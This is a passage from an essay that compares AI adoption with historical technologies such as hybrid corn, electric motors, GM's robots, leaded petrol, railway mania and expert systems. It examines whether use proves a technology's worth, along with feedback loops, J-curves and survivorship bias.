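AI is only part of the explanation for the rise. American job vacancies were close to a record high in spring 2022, so the number of applicants per job would probably have risen anyway as hiring slowed. One-click applications and software that filters résumés by keyword are also much older than ChatGPT. LinkedIn sells AI tools to recruiters, so it has an interest in reporting that recruiters want more of them.

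In a 2025 study of cover letters on the marketplace Freelancer.com, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found a second reason for employers to change how they screen people. Before language models, a letter tailored to the job was a sign that a worker would make an effort and finish the work. Once AI could write such letters, employers couldn't learn much from them and had less reason to read them themselves. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if employers lost the information in the letters altogether, they would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

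Automated screening can then encourage more people to write with AI. In simulations published by Jiannan Xu and colleagues in 2025, language models tended to favor résumés they had generated. Simulated applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes to the screening reduced this bias by more than half, so employers who know about it can weaken this incentive to use AI. Employers can also limit the number of applications they accept or ask for a short piece of supervised work.

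The screening can still work well. Email filters exist because of spam, and they are still worth having. AI can also help employers to hire well, as Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with job interviews showed. But feedback can make AI's benefits look larger than they are. In the example, an employer who automates all the reading saves 25 hours per vacancy, but 20 of those hours of reading are needed only because applicants use AI.

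A similar loop may be developing in science. *The Purpose of a System is What it Does* describes Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022 to help researchers who were "buried under a mass of papers". Galactica could produce many convincing but inaccurate papers in an hour, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. Three years later, the AI-detection company Pangram estimated that AI had written about 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Another conference, AAAI, received about 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, more than twice as many as the year before, and officially added AI-written reviews to the human ones. Nobody knows how much of that growth AI caused, since the field was also attracting more researchers.

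### Whether the purpose of a system is what it does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" seems to make questions about motives unnecessary. Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce. On that assumption, the purpose of Robodebt was to charge people money they did not owe.

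The blogger Scott Alexander objected in April 2025 that the maxim turns every side effect into a goal. A cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is trying to cure them all, and New York does not run its buses to emit carbon dioxide. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the maxim's initials), Alexander answers readers who defended a milder version, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it serves a hidden purpose. Alexander agrees, but points out that a system can also fail because its task is hard or because several groups are pulling it in different directions, so one has to look at the particular case.

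A reader replied that people who keep running a system when they know its results have tacitly accepted those results. This is the best defence of Beer's maxim, but accepting a harm is different from wanting it. The Australian government's refusal to stop after the tribunal's rulings is strong evidence of indifference. Showing that the government wanted false debts would require evidence that it would have rejected a system that found only real ones.

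The maxim is even less helpful with feedback loops. Nobody designed the one in hiring, and neither applicants nor employers want it, so it is odd to call 500 applications per vacancy anyone's purpose. One reader pointed out that a system can end up doing something that nobody involved wants. Alexander agreed that such situations, for example a nuclear arms race, are worth discussing but thought "purpose" was the wrong word for them. Davies, who draws on Beer's work, describes them better. New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"* summarises an interview in which he said that a system is not conscious and has no incentives, but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli".

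Of the three claims, only feedback requires neither bad motives nor carelessness. The evidence for its separate steps is good, but nobody has measured how much of the demand for AI it explains. Indifference has the strongest evidence, because courts and a royal commission have examined what officials knew and when. The system they examined, however, was much simpler than today's AI. The case for intention is the weakest. Even Noble, who had engineers' recollections and detailed records, did not show that managers would have chosen differently if the choice had not affected their control over workers.

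## How use can prove a technology's worth

Noble attacked the idea that practical use filters out bad technologies. Some of the best evidence for that idea comes from American farms, where hybrid corn began to replace older varieties in the early 1930s. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing specially bred parent lines, and the good hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties.

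### Why Iowa switched before Alabama

The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why some areas switched to hybrids years before others, and why some switched faster. Almost everywhere, the share of corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve. It rose slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described these curves with the logistic function:

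P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The slope, b, determines how fast farmers switched. The constant a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, which sets its origin. Griliches defined the origin as the year an area first planted 10 percent of its corn land with hybrids. An area takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling if the slope is 1, and eight years if the slope is 0.5.

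An S-curve doesn't prove that a technology works. Diseases often follow one too, spreading slowly while few people have them and slowly again once few are left to infect, and a useless fad could do the same. The reasons adoption differed between areas are better evidence. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) traced those differences largely to profit.

The date a region began using hybrid corn depended on the seed companies. A hybrid that does well in Iowa may fail where the growing season is different, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and companies started where they expected to sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa reached 10 percent of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Many southern farmers looked slow to adopt hybrids because they had no good one to buy.

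The slope depended on how much farmers stood to gain. A 15 percent increase adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Areas with high yields and a lot of corn on each farm therefore had the most to gain, and they switched fastest. Griliches suggests that this is because a bigger reward is a stronger incentive and because people notice a big difference sooner than a small one. Since harvests vary with the weather, a farmer might recognise an extra 7.5 bushels after a season or two but need many more seasons to be sure of 3.

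The ceiling on adoption also followed profit. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, planted almost nothing but hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption leveled off at 30 to 60 percent because hybrids were profitable there only on better or irrigated land.

Almost all farmers also tested hybrid seed on only part of their crop at first, so a bad result would have cost them little. As Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest, imitation may help explain why Iowa's farmers took years to begin, but it doesn't by itself explain why areas with more to gain switched faster.

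A more serious difficulty is that areas where corn grew poorly also tended to have poor farmers, who may have been slow to switch for reasons other than profit. Griliches admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate. But farmers on the western edge of the Corn Belt were not poor, and they still switched slowly, as the profit explanation predicts.

### Products that improve once people use them

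Hybrid corn was already better than its rivals when most farmers first bought it. A technology can also start poor and improve because people use it. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described one way this happens, which he called "learning by using". Engineers cannot fully predict how a complicated product will behave over years of service, so some knowledge comes only from its users. Airlines learned how long jet engines could safely run between overhauls, which saved money without any change to the engine. Manufacturers also used experience with early jets to design longer versions that carried more passengers.

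Both kinds of learning occur with AI. A supplier can fix faults that users report, and users find out which tasks to give the model. The sales staff whose employer made them use an algorithm to choose teachers seem to have learned in the second way. But a supplier learns only from the problems it hears about. If a customer gives up on a chatbot, the company may record the conversation as a success.

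The business scholar Clayton Christensen described another route in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A new product is worse than the established one by the usual standards, but cheaper or more convenient. Established companies ignore it because their best customers don't want it, so it sells to people who need less or who couldn't afford the older product. Those sales pay for improvements, and eventually the product is good enough for the established companies' own customers. One of Christensen's examples is the steel minimill, a small plant that makes steel from scrap. At first, minimill steel was good enough for little more than the bars that reinforce concrete, but the minimills improved it and moved on to more demanding products.

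If Christensen is right, poor early output is no reason to expect a technology to fail. Language models fit this part of his account because they have improved greatly since Roth mocked them in 2024, though much of the improvement came from more computing power and better training rather than from users' experience. But Christensen's early customers chose the worse product, as someone who can't afford a lawyer might gladly choose a chatbot that is usually right. A legal-aid client has not made that choice when the office replaces its lawyer with the same chatbot.

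Critics object to how Christensen selected cases. In a 2014 New Yorker article, the historian Jill Lepore argued that the examples were handpicked and that some companies Christensen treated as casualties had gone on to do well. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh reported that experts had reviewed 77 of Christensen's cases and thought only seven fitted all four main elements of the theory.

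Another problem is survivorship bias, the error of judging all cases by those that lasted long enough to be remembered. People remember the minimills because their steel got better. Estimating how often bad products become good would also require counting the products that stayed bad.

### Why the gains from electric motors came decades late

American factories probably first ran machines with electric motors in 1883, but productivity in manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what happened in between. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. When owners first bought electric motors, they usually just replaced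 the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, and no longer needed the shafts. They could then place machines in the order of the work instead of in rows beneath a shaft, and could build lighter buildings because these no longer had to support the shafts.

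*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in manufacturing in 1899 and did not supply more than half until the 1920s. In the figures Devine reproduces, output per hour worked rose 47 percent in the 30 years to 1919 and 72 percent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, also began to rise.

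In a 1990 paper that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, Paul David blamed the delay on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for steam and water power. At first, large factories could also run their machines more cheaply with steam. Someone who believes that use proves a technology's worth can therefore argue that even the delay reflected sensible decisions by buyers.

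David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to a new kind of factory organised around the electric motor. David had found that industries' productivity gains were strongly associated with their use of unit drive. But manufacturers were also mechanising the movement of materials in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the motors.

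### Investment that the accounts leave out

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers an explanation that could apply to computers, electric motors and AI. Firms adopting a major new technology must spend money and time training staff, writing software and reorganising work, but the accounts mostly do not record the result as an asset. Measured productivity therefore falls or stalls while firms make the investment and rises when it pays off, which looks roughly like a J on a graph.

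Suppose a firm employs 100 people, who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. In year 1, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI. In year 2 they return to their old jobs, and from then on the new way of working adds $300,000 a year to the firm's output.

| Year | Measured output | Output per employee | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | 0 |
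| 1 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | −$1.0 million |
| 2 | $10.3 million | $103,000 | −$0.7 million |
| 3 | $10.3 million | $103,000 | −$0.4 million |
| 4 | $10.3 million | $103,000 | −$0.1 million |
| 5 | $10.3 million | $103,000 | +$0.2 million |

If the reorganisation was worth the $1 million it cost, the staff were as productive in year 1 as in year 0, but the accounts left out a tenth of what they produced. From year 2 the accounts overstate the staff's productivity, because the apparent 3 percent gain is a return on an asset that the accounts don't show.

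But a J-shaped graph does not prove that the investment was worthwhile. This firm recovers its money only in year 5. If its new way of working became obsolete at the end of year 4, the graph up to then would have the same dip and rise, but the firm would have lost $100,000.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in productivity growth in the 2018 version of their paper. With only one kind of investment, it comes to:

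understatement of growth = unmeasured investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Suppose unmeasured investment equals 2 percent of output and investment grows by 30 percent a year, while the capital stock grows by 5 percent. Official productivity growth is then half a percentage point a year too low (0.02 × 25). If investment later stops growing while capital still grows by 5 percent, official growth is a tenth of a point too high. The error disappears once the two grow at the same rate.

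Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If investors value companies at more than the assets on their books, and the gap is larger for companies that have invested heavily in software, the researchers treat the extra as the value of training, reorganisation and other unrecorded work. After adjusting for computer hardware and software in this way, they estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. The effects of AI were then small but growing.

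This method depends on investors valuing companies roughly correctly. During the craze for ".com" names, it would have counted some of their enthusiasm as a valuable hidden asset. A short bubble has less effect on data that go back to 1961, as theirs do, but it could badly distort an estimate based on a few recent years of AI companies' share prices.

### AI in the largest American companies

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) looks at how financial results vary with AI use among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The researchers had a language model score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business), based on the passages about AI in its annual reports for 2016 to 2025. By 2025, 21 percent of the companies used AI in production or had integrated it deeply, up from 5 percent in 2022. Two-thirds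 of that 21 percent were technology companies.

Yu and colleagues then compared each company's results at different stages of adoption, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Outside the technology sector, profit margins followed a J-curve. They were 2.7 percentage points lower when a company was piloting AI than when it wasn't using it, and 12.6 points higher when it had integrated AI deeply. Technology companies showed no clear dip, and their margins were about 5 points higher with deep integration.

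Productivity, measured as revenue per employee, did not follow the same pattern. Outside the technology sector, it was about 4 percent lower in the early stages of AI use and no different from the starting level after deep integration. Capital spending had no clear relationship with AI use, probably because most companies rent AI and record the cost as a running expense.

The 12.6-point gain is too large to accept as an effect of AI without much better evidence. The average margin in the sample was about 12 percent, so a gain of that size would mean that AI roughly doubled profits. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached that stage. They also employed about 20 percent more people at that stage, after the same adjustments. If AI had raised their margins mainly by replacing staff, revenue per employee should have risen. These companies may already have been successful and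 able to afford to do a lot with AI.

The scoring could also have produced part of the result. A company receives a 5 only if AI appears to be central to its strategy and financial performance, and a company with high profits has more reason to describe AI that way in its annual report. Yu and colleagues present their results as correlations. Most companies in the pilot stage have not yet reached deep integration, so nobody knows whether their margins will recover.

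### When the J-curve becomes an excuse

A manager can explain almost any disappointing result by claiming that the firm is still at the bottom of the J-curve. The history of electric motors makes this claim sound more reasonable than it is, because it suggests that a 40-year wait might be normal.

David, who made the comparison between motors and computers famous, warned against using it to predict that a surge in productivity must come. In the late 1980s computers had spread about as far through the American economy as electric motors had through its factories around 1900. David thought this was a fair reason to say that it was too soon for disappointment. But firms can also spend years on what he calls "blind alleys", which never produce gains.

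Griliches left room for a similar excuse. He predicted that where farmers seemed to have passed up a profitable innovation, a closer look would show it had been less profitable than it appeared. That would have been impossible to refute if he had inferred profit from whether farmers switched. But he measured profit independently, using yields and the amount of corn on each farm, so slow switching in the areas with the most to gain would have counted against his theory.

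The J-curve needs a similar check. A firm that claims to be investing should be able to name what it is building, such as a redesigned process or a trained team. If it has only bought licences, it probably has no hidden asset that could pay off later. The costs should also fall once the work is finished. If employees still spend as many hours correcting the AI's output three years later, those hours are a running cost. The firm can also set a deadline. In the worked example, the manager can calculate at the start that the gain of $300,000 a year has to last more than three years and four months.

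Researchers could test the idea by following many firms that reorganised around AI at about the same time and comparing them with similar firms that did not. If the first group had finished reorganising and still had neither higher output nor lower costs by the date set in advance, that would be evidence against a J-curve. A supporter might reply that the wait should start again because a better model has since come out. But if the new model makes some of the earlier reorganisation useless, the firm has lost the money it spent on that part, and later gains have to cover that loss as well.

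### Who can learn from using AI

Hybrid corn was close to an ideal case for proof in use. Farmers could judge the seed by their yields at every harvest. The farmers who bought the seed also grew the corn, and they could go back to their old seed the next spring. The villagers in New Mexico went back to theirs because of the taste, which yield figures would not have shown. Factory owners got much slower feedback from electric motors, but they paid for their own power and machinery, so they still had reason to learn.

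A freelance programmer choosing an AI coding tool is in a similar position to the farmer. The programmer runs the code and often finds out within minutes whether it works. If it doesn't, the programmer has to fix it, and can cancel the subscription and try another tool next month. When many people in this position keep paying for a tool, that is good evidence that it helps them.

Even so, the programmer sees only some of the code's quality. A security flaw may cause no trouble for a year, and by then someone else may be maintaining the program. An employed programmer may also have no choice of tool, or may be using it needlessly to raise a token count. Heavy use at a company that requires it is therefore much weaker evidence than the freelancer's renewed subscription.

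Suppose someone on benefits asks a government chatbot whether a weekend job will affect their payments, and it wrongly answers no. They may find out only months later, when the agency demands money back. They asked because they didn't know the rules, so they could hardly have spotted the mistake. The agency chose the chatbot, perhaps to shorten its phone queues, and has a record of a question answered in a minute without any staff time. The claimant cannot take their case to a different agency.

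The number of people using the chatbot would be almost no evidence of its quality, because they would have to use it whether it was good or bad. It might still be excellent, since it would be available at night and might be right more often than overworked staff.

The agency can make up for some of what is missing. It could have experts check a random sample of answers every month and publish the results. If 25 of 500 answers were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3 and 7 percent, and the agency would know this long before the claimants did. It could also let claimants speak to a person instead of the chatbot, and cancel debts caused by the chatbot's wrong answers, so that it bore some of the cost of the mistakes.

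## Earlier technologies that spread without proving their worth

People who say that technologies prove themselves in use tend to mention ones that lasted, such as electric light, cars or the internet. They rarely mention the electric taxis of Victorian London. According to UnHerd, a fleet was on the streets in 1897, and hydraulic lifts could replace the taxis' batteries in minutes. The taxis were gone within about two years.

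Leaving out technologies that disappeared produces survivorship bias. Suppose 100 technologies start out poor, 20 of them improve, and the other 80 disappear. Someone who looks a century later at only the 20 still in use will conclude that poor technologies always improve, when only one in five did.

Electric taxis are back in London, so a technology that looks like a failure at one time may succeed later. Some technologies also last for decades without doing what people use them for, so survival doesn't show that a technology works. The best counts of such technologies come from medicine.

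### Treatments that turned out not to help

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed 2,044 articles published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. In 146 of the 363 (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result known as a medical reversal. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed that the practice worked, and 79 were inconclusive.

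The share of medicine that is useless may be lower than 40 percent, because researchers seldom spend years testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 are useless. If researchers test 50 of the useless ones and 50 of the 900 good ones, half of their tests will end in a reversal, although only a tenth of all the practices are useless.

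The share of reversals also varies by journal. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked only at randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. They found 396 reversals, about 24 percent of the trials of established practices. They counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or some doctors used it outside trials, even if it was not widespread. In cancer journals, the share was 13 percent (64 of 495 trials), according to *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*.

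So nobody knows what share of medical practice is useless. But these counts show that doctors adopted hundreds of practices that didn't work, even though they have long training and usually want their patients to recover.

One of the 396 reversals concerned a device that automatically squeezes the chest after a cardiac arrest, replacing compressions done by hand. It seemed likely to help because paramedics get tired and press less deeply. American regulators cleared one such device for sale in 2002. In a trial published in 2006, 5.8 percent of the patients treated with the device lived to leave hospital, compared with 9.9 percent of those treated by hand. That difference could have been chance, but fewer of the device's patients left hospital with good brain function. Larger trials in the following decade found about the same survival with either method.

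Paramedics could hardly have learned this from experience. At the rates in the 2006 trial, a crew that treated 20 such patients a year would expect about two to survive if it worked by hand and about one if it used the device. That difference would be hard to tell from chance for years. Farmers who tried hybrid corn could compare more easily because they could grow both kinds of seed in the same summer.

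Somebody therefore has to pay for a trial, and the supplier has little reason to. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry alone funded only 9 percent of the trials that led to reversals, while 64 percent had no industry funding. They write that even after a reversal, doctors give up the practice slowly and with resistance.

### What became of the technologies on Gartner's hype cycle

When a technology disappoints, its supporters often reply that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. They are usually thinking of the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this curve, expectations rise sharply to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then recover as people find practical uses. Gerard, a critic of blockchain projects, traces the curve to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick observed that publicity for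 an innovation peaks well before the innovation becomes useful, but he did not assume that every innovation would.

Gartner has placed dozens of technologies on the curve over the years. The investor Michael Mullany looked up what became of them because he could not find anyone else who had. His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) reports that few technologies had followed the curve from beginning to end.

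The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with Gartner's data and some calculations of its own. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went through excitement and disappointment and then came into wide use. Of those that fell into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten did not recover. Together, these figures imply that about half of all the technologies fell into the trough, since the four in ten that recovered make up a fifth of the total. Others, such as cloud computing, spread without falling into it.

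These numbers are rough. Gartner chooses technologies that people are already talking about and places them on the curve by judgement. Some disappear from later charts without explanation, and the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already in the recovery phase. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also found inconsistencies in Gartner's own data. Any such count stops at some date, so a technology counted as a failure may still recover. The numbers are good enough to show that a slump does not guarantee a recovery, but not to estimate the odds for a particular technology.

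The Economist's article shows how badly such odds can mislead. In August 2024, when the share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4 to 5.1 percent, the article suggested "easy come, easy go" as a guide to AI's future. A year later the share was above 9 percent.

### General Motors and its robots

Histories of single technologies can show what the counts leave out, such as who paid for a failure and how people discovered it. General Motors (GM) paid for the failure of robots it had bought. In the early 1980s, GM was losing customers to Japanese carmakers, and its chief executive, Roger Smith, expected robots to win them back.

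*A case study to consider for AI adoption* (Repenning and Kieffer, 2025) describes robots that painted each other instead of the cars and welded doors shut. The automated factories struggled to match the productivity of those that relied on people, and they cost much more. Smith also used the robots in wage negotiations, telling car workers that each extra dollar they asked for made "a thousand more robots start looking practical".

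Toyota first tried robots on a small scale, in jobs that were dangerous or physically exhausting, and used what it learned in the next round. In 1984 it also began running a former GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with GM. The plant rehired most of its old workers and had fairly ordinary machinery. By 1987 it needed 19 hours of work to assemble a car, while GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 and produced about three times as many defects, according to *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos. The comparison suggests that GM could have gained a great deal without robots, though it doesn't measure the harm they did, because Framingham was not one of Smith's robot factories. Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and tried full automation there too.

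GM did lose customers to its competitors. Its share of the American car market fell from about 45 percent to about 35 percent during Smith's decade in charge, though the robots were only one of several reasons. Repenning and Kieffer, who teach management at MIT and sell a book on improving how organisations work, conclude that Smith had the right idea but introduced it badly. They exaggerate when they write that robots now do most car assembly, since people still fit many of the parts, but robots do weld and paint cars almost everywhere. Over many years, a poor technology improved and GM lost business partly because it had bought the robots too early. People who trust use to show whether a technology works would expect both results.

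### Film, radio and television in the classroom

American schools bought machines that teachers then hardly used. Thomas Edison predicted in 1922 that films would largely replace textbooks within a few years. Enthusiasts made similar predictions for radio in the 1930s and television in the 1950s. The historian Larry Cuban found in *Teachers and Machines* (1986) that each medium took up only a small part of classroom time.

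Cuban starts his explanation with the fact that reformers and administrators chose the machines, while teachers had to fit them into lessons. A teacher might have to order a film weeks ahead, share one projector with the whole school and hope it worked. Radio and television programmes came on at fixed times, whether or not the class was ready. Teachers kept using textbooks and blackboards because they could start or stop using them at any moment. When the machines went unused, their promoters often blamed the teachers.

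In most studies of the time, pupils learned about as much from televised lessons as from ordinary ones. A school could therefore waste its money on television even if the lessons were adequate.

Teachers protected their pupils from the worst consequences by ignoring the machines they didn't find useful. But schools kept buying new ones, because the people who bought them had not had to teach with the earlier ones.

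### The railway boom of the 1840s

Investors bore the losses from the British railway boom of the 1840s, and the public got the railways. Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters were among the many Britons who bought railway shares. Share prices fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012).

Promoters had said that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10 percent of its cost. Most lines cost 50 to 100 percent more than that, and they seem to have brought in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year, or 2.5 to 5 percent of their cost, before the expense of running the trains. The East Anglian Railway did especially badly. Its promoters had forecast annual profits of 7.7 percent of what it would cost to build, but in 1855 its entire revenue was only 3.7 percent of what it had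 cost.

During the railway boom of the 1840s, trustworthy figures available at the time suggested that there would not be enough passengers and freight, as Odlyzko (2010) points out in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. But investors remembered the railway boom of the 1830s, which had also looked like a disaster at first and turned out to be profitable, as Odlyzko (2010) shows in *This time is different*. The lesson they drew from that experience was wrong for the 1840s. Economic historians still disagree about how irrational the investors were, because share prices also followed changes in dividends.

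The length of railway in service roughly tripled, from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851. In 1855 The Economist called the railways an honour to the age and country but said that "commercially, they are great failures". Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy as a whole.

But the historian William Quinn told the economist and journalist Tim Harford that the boom left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems, while much of Europe planned its railways centrally. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) also quotes a description of the 1830s boom in which two to four rival companies proposed the same route at once. Comparing the network Britain got with no railways at all makes the boom look better than it was, so the fair comparison is with the network Britain could have built more calmly.

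Even so, the railways show that investors can lose a fortune on a technology that works. A collapse in AI companies' shares would be evidence that investors had paid too much for them, but only weak evidence about whether AI works. Odlyzko told Harford that he was not impressed by comparisons between railways and AI, because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. That is a reasonable objection to some forecasts of AI profits, but it is less convincing when applied to a programmer who uses AI to write code every day and knows what it is for.

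### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol did what its buyers wanted. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at GM's research laboratory, discovered that a small amount of a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel burns unevenly. Manufacturers could then build more powerful and efficient engines.

In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a refinery in New Jersey. Sales of leaded petrol stopped the following year while a committee of experts looked into the danger to the public. The committee examined about 250 men, most of them drivers or garage workers, and in 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. But it also warned that harm might appear only after longer exposure, and asked for more research. For the next four decades, the lead and petrol industries paid for most of that research.

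In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States had started to reduce the lead in petrol a few years earlier, and it banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

Drivers could not have discovered this harm by driving. They correctly noticed that their engines ran well, which is partly why leaded petrol stayed on the market for so long. A child who breathed the exhaust might lose a few IQ points, which no parent could detect or trace to passing cars. Researchers found the harm by measuring lead in large numbers of children, most of whom had no say in which fuel was used.

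### AI's own precedent

The AI industry has had a boom and a bust before. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by applying handwritten rules. One rule might be that a patient with certain symptoms and a certain test result is likely to have a particular infection. Programmers often had to interview specialists for months to collect these rules.

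Some expert systems were very good. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists judged 65 percent of its recommendations for meningitis patients acceptable, while the five Stanford faculty members tested scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. Yet hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care. Doctors would have had to sit at a terminal and answer a long series of questions about each patient.

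The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation had more success with XCON, a program that worked out which parts each customer's order needed. XCON reportedly saved the company $40 million a year by the mid-1980s, but staff had to keep rewriting its rules as the products changed.

The field's grandest promises went unmet, and research money dried up in what became known as an "AI winter", according to The Economist's *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in*. In 1992, the information-systems researcher T. Grandon Gill telephoned to find out what had happened to nearly all the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse, but about a third were thriving. Gill reported in 1995 that companies seldom abandoned a system because of poor technical performance or a failure to save money. More often, users had not accepted it, its developers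 had left, or the company's priorities had changed.

Gill's survey avoids the worst of survivorship bias because he started from a catalogue made before the outcome was known. It still leaves out projects that failed before they reached the catalogue.

### The Luddites and their stockings

Workers sometimes notice poor quality before buyers do. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Though they are famous for opposing technology, many of those in Nottinghamshire knitted stockings for a living on frames that had existed in some form for two centuries. They objected to falling wages and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings that employers cut from a wide piece of knitted cloth and sewed together. Customers in a shop could not easily tell a cut-up from a properly knitted stocking, but the seams tended to come apart, and the knitters feared that such goods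 would ruin the whole trade's reputation.

The knitters also asked Parliament to outlaw cut-ups, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in 1812. Most T-shirts today are cut and sewn from knitted cloth, so the method did become good enough. The improvement came too late to help the knitters, who had already lost their wages, or the people whose stockings had fallen apart.

### How AI compares

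Each of these cases resembles AI in some ways and differs from it in others:

| Case | Resemblance to AI today | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| GM's robots | Executives automate work they don't know in detail | A firm can try AI on a few tasks without rebuilding a factory |
| Classroom machines | The people who choose a tool often don't have to use it | Teachers and pupils can get AI for themselves |
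| Railways | Investors spend heavily before they know what the revenue will be | Track can last for decades, while AI chips go out of date in years |
| Leaded petrol | Buyers can benefit while other people are harmed | Lead did the same kind of harm everywhere, while AI's harms depend on its use |
| Expert systems | Success at one task encourages promises about many others | Language models don't need hand-written rules and can do a wide range of tasks |
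| Cut-up stockings | Poor work can look like good work when the customer gets it | AI can also do work that is better than the human version |

AI differs from these earlier technologies most in how fast it improves. The lead compound in petrol was the same in 1990 as in 1923, and a robot that GM installed in 1985 did not get better at painting by itself. An AI supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight. Roth's joke about a computer that couldn't do maths was out of date within two years.

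Rapid improvement would have helped in some of these cases but not in others. If GM's robots had become much more capable within two years, Smith's investment might have paid off. Better television programmes would still have been broadcast at the wrong time for many classes, and MYCIN was already as good as the specialists when hospitals ignored it. Leaded petrol would have done as much damage in a better engine. A new AI model can fix poor output without changing who chooses the tool or who bears the harm.

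Fast improvement also makes AI harder to test. A pill doesn't change, so a good trial of it can be useful for decades, but by the time a two-year trial of an AI tool ends, the model tested may no longer be sold. This weakens old evidence of success as well as old evidence of failure. A hospital whose 2024 tool worked well can't assume that the version its supplier installs in 2026 will make the same kinds of mistakes, or as few of them.

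An analogy can disprove a general rule. Leaded petrol shows that a technology can stay on the market for decades while doing serious harm, and the railways show that a financial crash doesn't mean a technology is useless. But a handful of cases can't show how likely either outcome is for AI, because people remember them for being striking. Looking for one case that AI as a whole resembles would also be a mistake, because a coding assistant that a programmer pays for and a chatbot that a benefits office makes its claimants use may run on the same model yet have very different histories.

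A survey like Gill's would be more informative than another analogy. Researchers could list the AI projects that companies and public agencies began in 2026, before anyone knows which will succeed, and follow up on all of them in 2031. They would need to ask the people who used the tools as well as the executives who bought them, and find out why each abandoned project ended.

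## How good AI output is and what it costs to check

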